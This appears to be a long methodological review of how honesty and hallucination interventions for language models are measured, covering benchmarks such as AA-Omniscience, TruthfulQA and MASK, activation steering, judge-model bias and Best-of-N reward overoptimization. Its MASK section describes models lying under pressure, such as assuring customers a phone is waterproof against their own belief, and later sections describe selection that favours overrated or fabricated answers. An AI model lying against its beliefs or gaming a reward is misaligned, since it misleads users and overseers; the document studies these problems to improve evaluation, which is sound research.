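*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that scores knowledge and guessing together, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Their employer, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched version 1.1 with 3,000 questions in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all wrong, partial and declined answers. This rate fell from 100% to 30% in the invented example. The table combines figures from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

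| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and a partial answer or none the other 41%. The 59% is not the share of all its answers that were false.

The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon therefore scores higher when right and wrong answers count equally, but Fable would score higher if a wrong answer counted less than about half as much as a right one.

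These differences affect how much an intervention can achieve. If a model guesses often, simply asking it to be cautious might remove many of its errors. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses, so an intervention would have to improve it mainly by helping it answer more questions correctly. Hallucination rates can also fall without any loss of accuracy, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol (92%) and GPT-6 Astra (51%) on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

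Even a score that combines accuracy and hallucination can reward indiscriminate caution. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, the baseline in the invented example scores 6.0 points and the intervention 8.5. Making the baseline decline at random raises its score to 6.8, even though it loses 21 right answers. Researchers should therefore publish the three counts alongside any combined score.

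### TruthfulQA

For years, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the usual test for claims about honesty. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore counts as truthful even if the model could have given the right answer, because the researchers had no reliable way to tell what a model knew. A model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always declining to answer, so TruthfulQA also measures whether answers are informative.

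The best model in the original study was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The person who served as the human baseline scored 94% and 87% on these two measures. Changing GPT-3's prompt significantly affected its truthfulness but not the share of its answers that were both true and informative, as one would expect if the prompts mostly changed how cautious the model was.

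People marked the answers in the main results. As a cheaper alternative, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. Its labels matched those of human markers on 90% to 96% of answers from models left out of its training. Lin and colleagues trained a similar model to judge informativeness.

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form needs no judge, but a method can do well on it for the wrong reasons:

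- The way researchers add up token scores can favour longer answers, which explained much of DoLa's original gain.
- "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some questions, so a method can gain by making that phrase more likely.
- The false options repeat popular myths, so sceptical or negative wording may give away the true one. To check for this, a researcher can hide the questions and see whether the model still chooses better than chance.

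TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may also have seen them in training. Researchers once used TruthfulQA to measure several things that newer tests measure separately. AA-Omniscience measures knowledge and guessing, and MASK, described below, measures lying.

### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA to test an early form of activation steering. Their method, ITI, acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and selected the 48 heads whose probes did best. They then added α·σ·θ to the output of each selected head. Here θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the spread of activations in that direction,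 and α is the strength, set to 15.

Their main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. This product gives some credit for caution. Suppose a share a of the answers are true and informative, a share u are true but uninformative, and the remaining share f are false but informative. The product is then (1 − f)(1 − u), which equals a + fu. The extra fu is credit for answers that were not both true and informative. For the intervention that got 50 right, 15 wrong and declined 35, the product is 0.85 × 0.65, or 55%, although only 50% of the answers are both true and informative.

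The same assumptions give an estimate of the useful share in the original results. For ITI, dividing the product (43.5%) by the true share (49.1%) gives an informative share of 88.6%. The other 11.4% of answers are true but uninformative, and subtracting them from the true share gives a useful share of 37.7%. The table shows the LLaMA-7B results in percent, with this estimate in the last column.

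| Method | True | True × informative | Estimated true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.6 | 30.5 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 | 23.7 |
| ITI | 49.1 | 43.5 | 37.7 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 53.5 | 51.4 | 49.6 |

ITI and few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, produced almost the same share of true answers. But the prompted answers were all informative, so prompting had the higher product of true and informative shares. Adding ITI to few-shot prompting raised the share of true answers by four points but, judging by that product, added almost no answers that were both true and informative.

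The comparison between the two methods is reasonably fair, because both learned from the same 5% of TruthfulQA questions, but it doesn't show how either would do elsewhere. Lin and colleagues warned that using examples from the benchmark would probably overstate a model's truthfulness in real use.

Caution alone doesn't explain ITI's gains. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the product from 32.5% to 65.1%, and nearly all the answers remained informative. It raised LLaMA-7B's product by about 12 points, while a random direction had almost no effect in the same test. ITI also improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other multiple-choice tests, where the model could not decline to answer. But Li and colleagues report no few-shot prompting baseline for Alpaca or these other tests, so a good prompt might have done as well there too.

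At higher strengths, ITI also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. The team suggests that users set the strength, α, according to how much they want to avoid false answers, which means choosing a point on an error-coverage curve.

### Separating lies from mistakes

Factual tests can't detect lying, because they compare a model's answers with the truth and not with its beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed honesty benchmarks measure accuracy. MASK measures what a model believes, then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure.

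Suppose a system prompt tells a model to sell a phone and assure customers that it is waterproof. The researcher also asks the model whether the phone is waterproof, using a neutral prompt without the sales role. The model's assurance to customers is a lie if it answers no to the neutral prompt, and an honest mistake if it answers yes.

MASK has more than 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six categories, including well-known facts, invented statistics and repeating an earlier falsehood when challenged. In one category, the system prompt supplies the facts the model is supposed to hide, so the researcher doesn't need to ask what the model believes.

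Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models of the time did well on truthfulness tests but often lied under pressure. Simple methods, including edits to the model's activations, improved honesty.

In this test, a steering vector might change the model's answer to the neutral question as well as its answer under pressure. The two answers could then agree more often because the model's apparent belief had moved towards the lie. Researchers should first measure beliefs without the vector, then check whether the vector changes them.

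Evasive answers need a separate count. If the score counts only contradictions, a model that always replies "I can't discuss that" is scored as never lying, just as a model that always replied "No comment" was scored as fully truthful on TruthfulQA. A separate count would show whether an intervention replaced lies with true statements or with evasions.

Some MASK examples measure obedience as well as honesty. In one category, the user asks the model to write disinformation. A model that complies may not be deceiving the user, since both know the text is false. An intervention that makes the model refuse more harmful requests could therefore improve the score in this category without making the model's own statements more sincere. The plain-prompting control for MASK is an instruction never to state anything the model believes to be false, whatever role it is playing.

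### How judges treat hedged answers

Open-ended honesty tests often need a judge model, whose scores may depend on how confident an answer sounds. For example, "The treaty was signed in 1848" and "I think the treaty was signed in 1848" contain the same date. A judge marking correctness should give them the same score, while a judge of overall quality might score either one higher.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark for testing judges on answers that contain epistemic markers, which are phrases that signal how certain the writer is. In one part, the judge marks single answers to factual questions, and in the other, it chooses between two responses to an instruction. A team can use the same design to check its own judge before scoring an intervention that makes a model hedge more.

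Suppose a judge prefers the more confident wording in 60% of pairs with identical content. An intervention that adds hedges to 40% of the answers and changes nothing else would have a win rate of 46% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40%). If the judge's prompt emphasised honesty, the judge might instead prefer the hedged wording in 60% of pairs, and the same intervention would have a win rate of 54%.

Hedges help a reader only if hedged answers are wrong more often than confident ones. Hedges are useful if a model is right 50% of the time when it hedges and 85% when it doesn't, but not if it writes "I think" before every answer. A suitable placebo adds the same number of hedges to the baseline's answers at random. If the judge scores these as highly as the intervention's hedges, it is rewarding the wording and not whether the hedges mark the answers more likely to be wrong.

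A reward model that favors confident answers could cause problems earlier, when the method chooses an answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that training on such a reward pushes models towards detailed fabrications. Best-of-N with this reward model could have a similar effect without training, because it would select the most confident of several answers.

### A recent claim: PromptCD

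Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) claim in *PromptCD* that contrastive decoding between two prompts improves helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. At each step, the model runs once with a positive prompt that encourages the target behaviour and once with a negative prompt that discourages it. Each token's score is log P⁺ − γ·log P⁻, where P⁺ and P⁻ are its probabilities under the two prompts. They set γ to 0.5 and applied the usual plausibility constraint. In their speed tests, the second run made each token take 1.65 to 1.79 times as long.

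The honesty scores came from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form and from FActScore, which splits a long answer into separate claims and reports the share that a reference source supports. GPT-4.1-nano rated the claims. Both tests measure factual accuracy, but neither shows whether the model declines when it should or says what it believes.

The table compares ordinary decoding with PromptCD. MC1 is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gives the true answer the highest probability. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that was unsupported, assuming the published counts are averages per answer.

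| Model | MC1, % | FActScore, % | Claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.7 → 42.6 | 33.2 → 36.6 | 25.6 → 46.4 | 17 → 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 → 49.2 | 34.2 → 44.5 | 20.8 → 63.4 | 14 → 35 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 → 50.8 | 44.5 → 47.3 | 22.5 → 26.7 | 12 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.9 → 55.0 | 29.6 → 34.3 | 26.9 → 29.0 | 19 → 19 |

Both scores rose on every model, but answers from the two Llama models also became much longer. With PromptCD, a larger share of Llama 3's claims was supported, yet the number of unsupported claims per answer rose from 14 to about 35. A fair comparison again requires equal coverage, which for long answers means the same number of claims.

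The honesty baselines were ordinary decoding, the decoding methods DoLa and SLED, and RECITE, which has the model recite relevant knowledge before answering. They did not include the positive prompt alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from simply asking for honesty.

The helpfulness tests, which measured whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, suggest that this control matters. Averaged over four models and three datasets, answers matched the passage 59.4% of the time with ordinary decoding, 78.4% with a prompt-only baseline and 82.2% with PromptCD. The prompt alone achieved about five-sixths of PromptCD's gain, although PromptCD also gave fewer answers from memory.

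The missing honesty control would have been easy to run, because setting γ to 0 removes the negative prompt from the formula. Bi and colleagues tried values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on Llama 2. Averaged over three multiple-choice measures, the TruthfulQA scores were 39.6, 46.8 and 44.9, compared with 36.6 for ordinary decoding and 44.6 for SLED. The prompts were the same throughout, so the rise from 39.6 to 46.8 is evidence that the subtraction itself affects the score. The 46.8 also appears in the main results, so Bi and colleagues compared the values of γ on the test questions. Choosing the best γ on those questions probably explains little of the seven-point rise, but it could account for part of the 2.2-point lead over SLED.

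The subtraction could also change the score without using any information about honesty. If both prompts gave identical probabilities, the formula would reduce to (1 − γ)·log P. At γ = 0.5, this flattens the probabilities just as raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would. Greedy decoding would still choose the same tokens, but multiple-choice scores could change because they depend on the probabilities of whole answers. Using the positive prompt in both runs would be a suitable placebo, since it keeps the flattening and the plausibility constraint but removes the contrast between the prompts.

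## Checking scores with independent evaluators and human labels

A judge's mistakes matter more when the same judge also chooses the answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and a judge passes 85% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. The judge then passes 55% of the model's ordinary answers (42.5% of all answers are correct and pass, and 12.5% are wrong and pass).

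Now suppose a team samples 16 answers to each question and returns one that the judge passed. If the team scores the results with the same judge, it will report a success rate of almost 100%, but the true rate is 42.5/55, or 77%. Selection did help, but the team can't measure by how much with this judge, because the judge has already marked every remaining wrong answer correct.

A selection score can show that the search worked as designed, but showing that the answers improved requires an evaluator that was not used to choose them, such as a test program, an unrelated judge or a group of people. The reward gain reported for ARGS is not independent evidence of improvement, because the same reward model guided the text and scored it.

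### How a score can rise while quality falls

Picking the highest-scoring response raises the score even if the score is meaningless, just as trying many useless steering strengths raises the best win rate. If scores were random and normally distributed, the best of 16 would on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, with no change in quality. A real reward model's score partly reflects quality. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, the best of 16 scores on average 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, while its true quality is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

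Noise like this reduces the real gain but never reverses it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that quality can also peak and then fall. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

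They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the base model, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For Best-of-N, they calculated it as log N − (N − 1)/N. This follows from the earlier result that Best-of-N makes a response N·u^(N−1) times as likely, where u is the share of responses that score below it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses, which equals log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u, and that average is −1/N.

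At N = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound, not always the exact value. For example, a model that always gives the same answer doesn't move at all, however large N is. The bound measures only how far the responses have moved, not whether they got better.

Gao and colleagues found that under Best-of-N, the proxy's own score kept rising with N, while the gold reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward is 0.90 at N = 16, peaks at 1.00 near N = 148 and falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000. They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it with a run at N = 60,000.

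More preference data delays the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-weight gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, N up to 8,192, and a number of training comparisons, M, that ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), so each extra comparison added less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but both curves grow slowly.

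In both studies the "true" reward is another model's score, which may itself be flawed. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Best-of-N on the GSM8K mathematics problems with three models and a small reward model. As N increased, the selected answers' average score rose, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

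Judge models have the same weakness as reward models. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on 1,920 programs with the results of unit tests, which run each program and check its output. After best-of-16 selection, verdicts from judges in several model families no longer matched the test results. Whether a judge was too generous depended on how strict its instructions were. Having the judge commit to its own solution first helped if it could solve the problem and hurt if it couldn't.

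### Two verdicts on Best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much true reward a method loses compared with an ideal method for choosing responses. The loss depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, which is how likely the base model is to produce the responses the ideal method would choose.

Their coverage coefficient is each response's probability under the ideal method divided by its probability under the base model, averaged over the ideal method's choices. A low coefficient means good coverage. If 5% of the base model's answers are correct and the ideal method picks only from those, every ratio is 1/0.05 and the coefficient is 20. Best-of-N would need 45 samples for a 90% chance of including a correct answer.

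Up to constants and logarithms, their bound on the loss from Best-of-N is C/N + ε√N, where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's responses. Increasing N reduces the first term because the samples are more likely to include a good response, but it increases the second because they are also more likely to include a bad response that the reward model overrates.

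Suppose one response in 1,000 is useless but gets the highest possible score. Best-of-16 returns such a response 1.6% of the time, Best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, and Best-of-8,192 almost always does. The reward model is equally accurate on ordinary responses in all three cases.

Even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed loss from Best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. For an error of 0.01, the two losses are about 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-N matches the better rate under uniform coverage, which limits the largest probability ratio as well as the average. When answers are either right or wrong, as in the 5% example, the largest and average ratios are equal, so well-tuned Best-of-N is close to optimal.

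Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much it can raise any response's probability. It multiplies the response's original probability by max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is the predicted reward, β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. If four equally likely responses have predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β is 0.2, then λ is 0.4 and the multipliers are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method therefore returns the top response 75% of the time and the second-best 25%. When the highest multiplier is 3, a useless response that the model would normally give 1 time in 1,000 appears at most 0.3% of the time, however many samples the method draws.

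In practice, the method estimates λ from a set of samples, then accepts each sample with probability proportional to its multiplier. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, in percent, for the small model Phi-3-Mini with four reward models. Each cell lists the result for Best-of-8,192 first and the pessimistic method second.

| Test | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
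| GSM8K | −5.6 / +0.9 | +4.1 / +5.6 | +12.1 / +12.0 | +13.1 / +12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +16.2 / +21.1 |
| MATH | +3.3 / +3.4 | +15.4 / +18.4 | +41.7 / +41.5 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, though many of the differences could be due to chance. Its clearest success was avoiding the loss on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used its best value of β but fixed N at 8,192 for Best-of-N. A smaller N might have avoided the same loss.

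*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is more favourable to Best-of-N than the first paper, which Block also co-authored. It measures success by win rate against the base model, and the reward model's error by how often that model ranks two ordinary responses in the wrong order. Under these definitions, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

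The two results are compatible because average reward depends on how good each response is, while a win rate only counts wins. A response that is better than 95% of the base model's output already wins 95% of the time. Replacing it with one that has a thousand times the reward could greatly increase the average reward but add at most five percentage points to the win rate. A win rate is therefore much less sensitive to the rare, extreme responses behind the unfavourable result for Best-of-N.

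Researchers should choose between these goals before they choose a method. Win rate suits comparing everyday helpfulness, but it is a poor goal for safety because a method could win on 98 of 100 prompts and give dangerous instructions on the other two.

According to both papers, too large an N does harm. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N samples, keeping the top N/M by score and returning one of these at random. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, the method picks from the top 100. With M fixed, extra samples make the cut-off more precise without pushing the choice further towards extreme scores. M still needs tuning, which requires a measure of quality other than the score.

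### Choosing N from labelled samples

The direct way to choose N is to run Best-of-N at several values and have people or a test program label the results, but this requires new labels for each value. Schweisthal and colleagues' estimator, BoN-DR, uses the same labels for every N. It needs one labelled response per prompt from the ordinary model, plus a pool of unlabelled samples.

The estimator gives each labelled response a weight of about N·F^(N−1), where F is the share of the pool that scores below it. At N = 8, a response that beats 90% of the pool gets a weight of 3.8, and a response in the middle gets 0.06. BoN-DR first uses a reward predictor to estimate how good the Best-of-N winners are. It then adds the weighted average of the predictor's errors on the labelled responses, so a poor predictor widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

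In a simulation with a deliberately flawed predictor and N = 256, estimates from the predictor alone were off by 0.37 on average, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value. BoN-DR's average error was 0.003, and its intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. But its intervals were 0.46 wide, compared with 0.05 at N = 8, because few labelled responses resemble the one selected from 256.

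Schweisthal and colleagues also suggest a cautious rule for choosing N. They calculate a lower confidence limit for the improvement at each N, adjusted for the number of N values tried, and pick the N with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, they use a single sample. On GSM8K, this rule chose a harmful N less often than picking the N with the highest estimated improvement did.

### When the selector and the judge are related

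Using a second model as the judge doesn't guarantee independence. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the fine-tuned models' answers.

Their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own "student" exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If a judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The full score averages this figure over both students, and it ranged from −1.5% to 37.1% across models and benchmarks. The bias was large whenever Gemini was one of the two judges and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama.

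Li and colleagues studied training data, but inference-time methods can create similar links to the judge. For example, if a reward model was trained on the judge's preferences, Best-of-N will select responses that match those preferences. This bias may be larger or smaller than in the training experiments.

*Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and still found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Using a judge from another family avoids this favouritism, but not mistakes that the families share.

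Adding more judges may not help much either. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 94% of the time. But *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that judges tend to disagree with people on the same comparisons, and that a majority of five did no better than the best single judge.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes using scores from judge models to improve a research agent's prompt. The researchers then rescored 12 fresh tasks with a judge from a different model family. The gain was 0.129 with this judge and 0.069 with the original judges, so judges favouring models from their own family can't explain it. One of the authors also labelled 48 examples without seeing the judge's decisions. The original judge of factual support agreed with 80% of these labels, and most of its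 errors were too lenient. This is a useful check, but the sample is small and an author is not an independent rater.

### Correcting the judge's errors

Human labels can correct for a judge's consistent errors. Suppose a baseline and an intervention both truly succeed on 50% of prompts. The judge passes 85% of successes from either system, but it also passes 25% of the baseline's failures and 35% of the intervention's, perhaps because the latter sound more convincing.

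| | Baseline | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Successes the judge passes | 0.50 × 85% = 42.5% | 0.50 × 85% = 42.5% |
| Failures the judge passes | 0.50 × 25% = 12.5% | 0.50 × 35% = 17.5% |
| Success rate the judge reports | 55% | 60% |

The judge reports a five-point gain although nothing has improved. More prompts would only make the false result look more certain.

Sensitivity is the share of successes that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects. If the judge passes a share q of all outputs, the true success rate is p = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the baseline, this gives (0.55 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.30/0.60, or 50%. For the intervention, it gives (0.60 + 0.65 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.25/0.50, also 50%.

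The team has to estimate the error rates separately for each system. If it pooled the labels and used the average specificity of 70% for both systems, the corrected rates would be 45.5% and 54.5%, and the false gain would grow from five points to nine.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that have an answer key, so he knew the true difference. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

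| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, the raw verdicts and the shared correction both favoured the wrong model with apparent confidence. Using separate error rates for each model removed that false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses at random. This divisor was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, so small errors in the estimated rates changed the result greatly.

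PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, estimates the success rate by taking the human success rate on a labelled sample and adding λ times the difference between the judge's pass rate on all responses and its pass rate on the labelled ones. Suppose people pass 48% of a labelled sample, and the judge passes 57% of that sample and 60% of all responses. With λ = 1, the estimate is 48 + (60 − 57), or 51%. PPI++ lowers λ when the judge is poor, which moves the estimate back towards the human labels. Even so, it can't fully make up for a very bad judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size.

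Such a correction can also reveal a gain that the judge missed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a judge favours long answers and a plain-writing prompt makes answers shorter. The raw scores show no measurable effect, but the corrected scores show that the prompt helped.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the correction based on error rates. If the labelled set and the test set have different success rates but the judge's error rates are the same on both, this correction remains valid, while the usual form of prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Their argument supports reusing labels across batches from one system, but not across two systems, where the judge's error rates may differ.

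### Collecting the labels

Labelers shouldn't know which system wrote a response or what the judge decided. The team should mix both systems' responses in random order and remove obvious clues, such as a phrase that only the intervention uses. Two people should label at least some of the same responses so the team can report how often they agree.

The labelled responses should be a random sample of each system's final output. Labelling only the responses that the judge passed would miss the successes it rejected. Labels on ordinary samples aren't suitable for Best-of-N either, because selection changes the mix of errors. In the opening example, the judge passed nearly all of the selected answers. Correcting that pass rate with the judge's error rates from ordinary answers would give a true success rate of (1.00 + 0.75 − 1)/0.60, or 125%, which is impossible.

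The error rates also apply only to one version of the judge and its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the balance of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's prompt. When most of the examples were accepted, measured accuracy on one video question-answering test rose by 26.8 points, although the answers were the same. Using mostly rejected examples had no comparable effect. If the team changes the judge or its prompt, it can keep the human labels but needs to run the new version on the labelled responses to measure its error rates.

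Human labels alone may give a more precise answer than labels combined with judge verdicts. If the team in the worked example had 200 labels for each system and unlimited judge verdicts, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±10 points with the human labels alone, ±15 with the error-rate correction and ±8 with PPI++. Detecting a real five-point gain 80% of the time would take roughly 1,100 labels per system with PPI++, though testing both systems on the same prompts could reduce this number.

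Lee and colleagues calculate when their correction beats using the same number of human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, it must be right more than about 85% of the time, even at a 50% success rate, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also cites a proof that a judge no more accurate than the systems it evaluates can't save more than half the human labels.

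Fiedler recommends that papers report whether the scores are raw or corrected, how many labels each system received, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals. If the judge's error rates are poor or differ greatly between systems, the team should make a weaker claim. Choosing whichever correction gives the best result would be another form of selective reporting.

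### The limits of human raters

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. But *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people, like judge models, often prefer answers that sound assertive or confirm what they already believe, even when those answers are wrong.

Biased human raters can produce the same false gain as in the worked example. If the baseline and the intervention both succeed 50% of the time, raters who recognise every success but also pass 10% of the baseline's failures and 20% of the intervention's will report success rates of 55% and 60%. Correcting a judge with their labels would reproduce this false gain, and collecting more labels from the same raters would narrow the interval around it without removing the bias.

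*BayesJudge* (2026) also treats human raters as fallible. It jointly estimates the raters' error patterns, the ambiguity of each comparison and the judge's position bias. Letting raters declare a tie helps identify comparisons with no clear winner, and showing the judge each pair in both orders helps measure its position bias. However, if every rater makes the same mistake, researchers can't distinguish agreement from accuracy without an outside standard.

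For factual questions, that standard can be a reference answer or a source that raters must check before deciding. Raters also have less room to be swayed by style when they judge whether a specific claim is true than when they choose the better answer. Helpfulness is harder to check because people's preferences are part of what researchers want to measure. As with judge models, asking separately about correctness, usefulness and presentation shows which of these drove the overall preference.

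## Testing whether the behaviour changed outside the benchmark

Even a perfectly accurate scorer measures behaviour only on the prompts in the test. A steering vector might make a model pick the honest option in multiple-choice questions but have no effect on what it writes in conversation. If a paper says an intervention makes a model more honest, readers will expect the change to hold for new prompts, different wording, open-ended answers, longer conversations and unfamiliar subjects.

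### Preparing the tests before seeing results

The team with the clarification vector could prepare these tests before it looks at any results:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Ambiguous messages from people who haven't seen the team's examples |
| Wording | The same messages rephrased, misspelt or translated |
| Answer format | Free replies, if the team built the vector from multiple-choice questions |
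| Length | An ambiguous request in the tenth turn of a conversation |
| Subject | Questions about software, if all the examples were about travel |

The team should change one thing at a time so it can tell what made the effect disappear. It should also decide in advance how large an effect would count as success. Otherwise it can dismiss each failed test as irrelevant to the vector's purpose.

Raj chose each vector's layer and strength on separate tuning questions and froze them before the final tests. Across 109 settings, steering moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the tuning questions and 12.4 points on new ones. So the selection process had not inflated the results, although the new questions had the same multiple-choice format.

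When an effect shrinks in a new setting, two ratios help to explain why. Suppose a vector built from travel questions raises the rate of clarifying questions by 38 points on travel and 12 points on software, so it keeps 32% of its effect. If a vector built from software questions raises the rate on software by only 13 points, the travel vector does 92% as well as the software vector. In that case, the effect shrank because software questions are hard to steer, and collecting different examples would hardly help.

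*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge hints in the prompt. The effect depended mainly on which dataset the researchers applied a vector to, not on which examples they built it from. Vectors from every dataset worked on the science questions in GPQA, but for one model, Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA was the only dataset on which steering worked consistently. Testing that model on GPQA alone would have made the method look much more general than it was.

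### From multiple choice to free answers

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, gave an early example of steered behaviour that failed to transfer. They steered a model towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes to its own programming. The model authorised a change to its tone when offered two options, but when asked the same question without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

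They argued that researchers should test an intervention in the setting where people will use it. Their own larger test only partly did this, because it measured how likely the steered model was to produce answers that GPT-4 had already written. It still revealed a problem that comparing two options can hide. A vector for preferring immediate rewards made the opposing answers less likely, as intended, but also made the matching answers slightly less likely.

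Raj repeated the free-answer test on four models, three of them newer. A judge model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 4, without being told which answers came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
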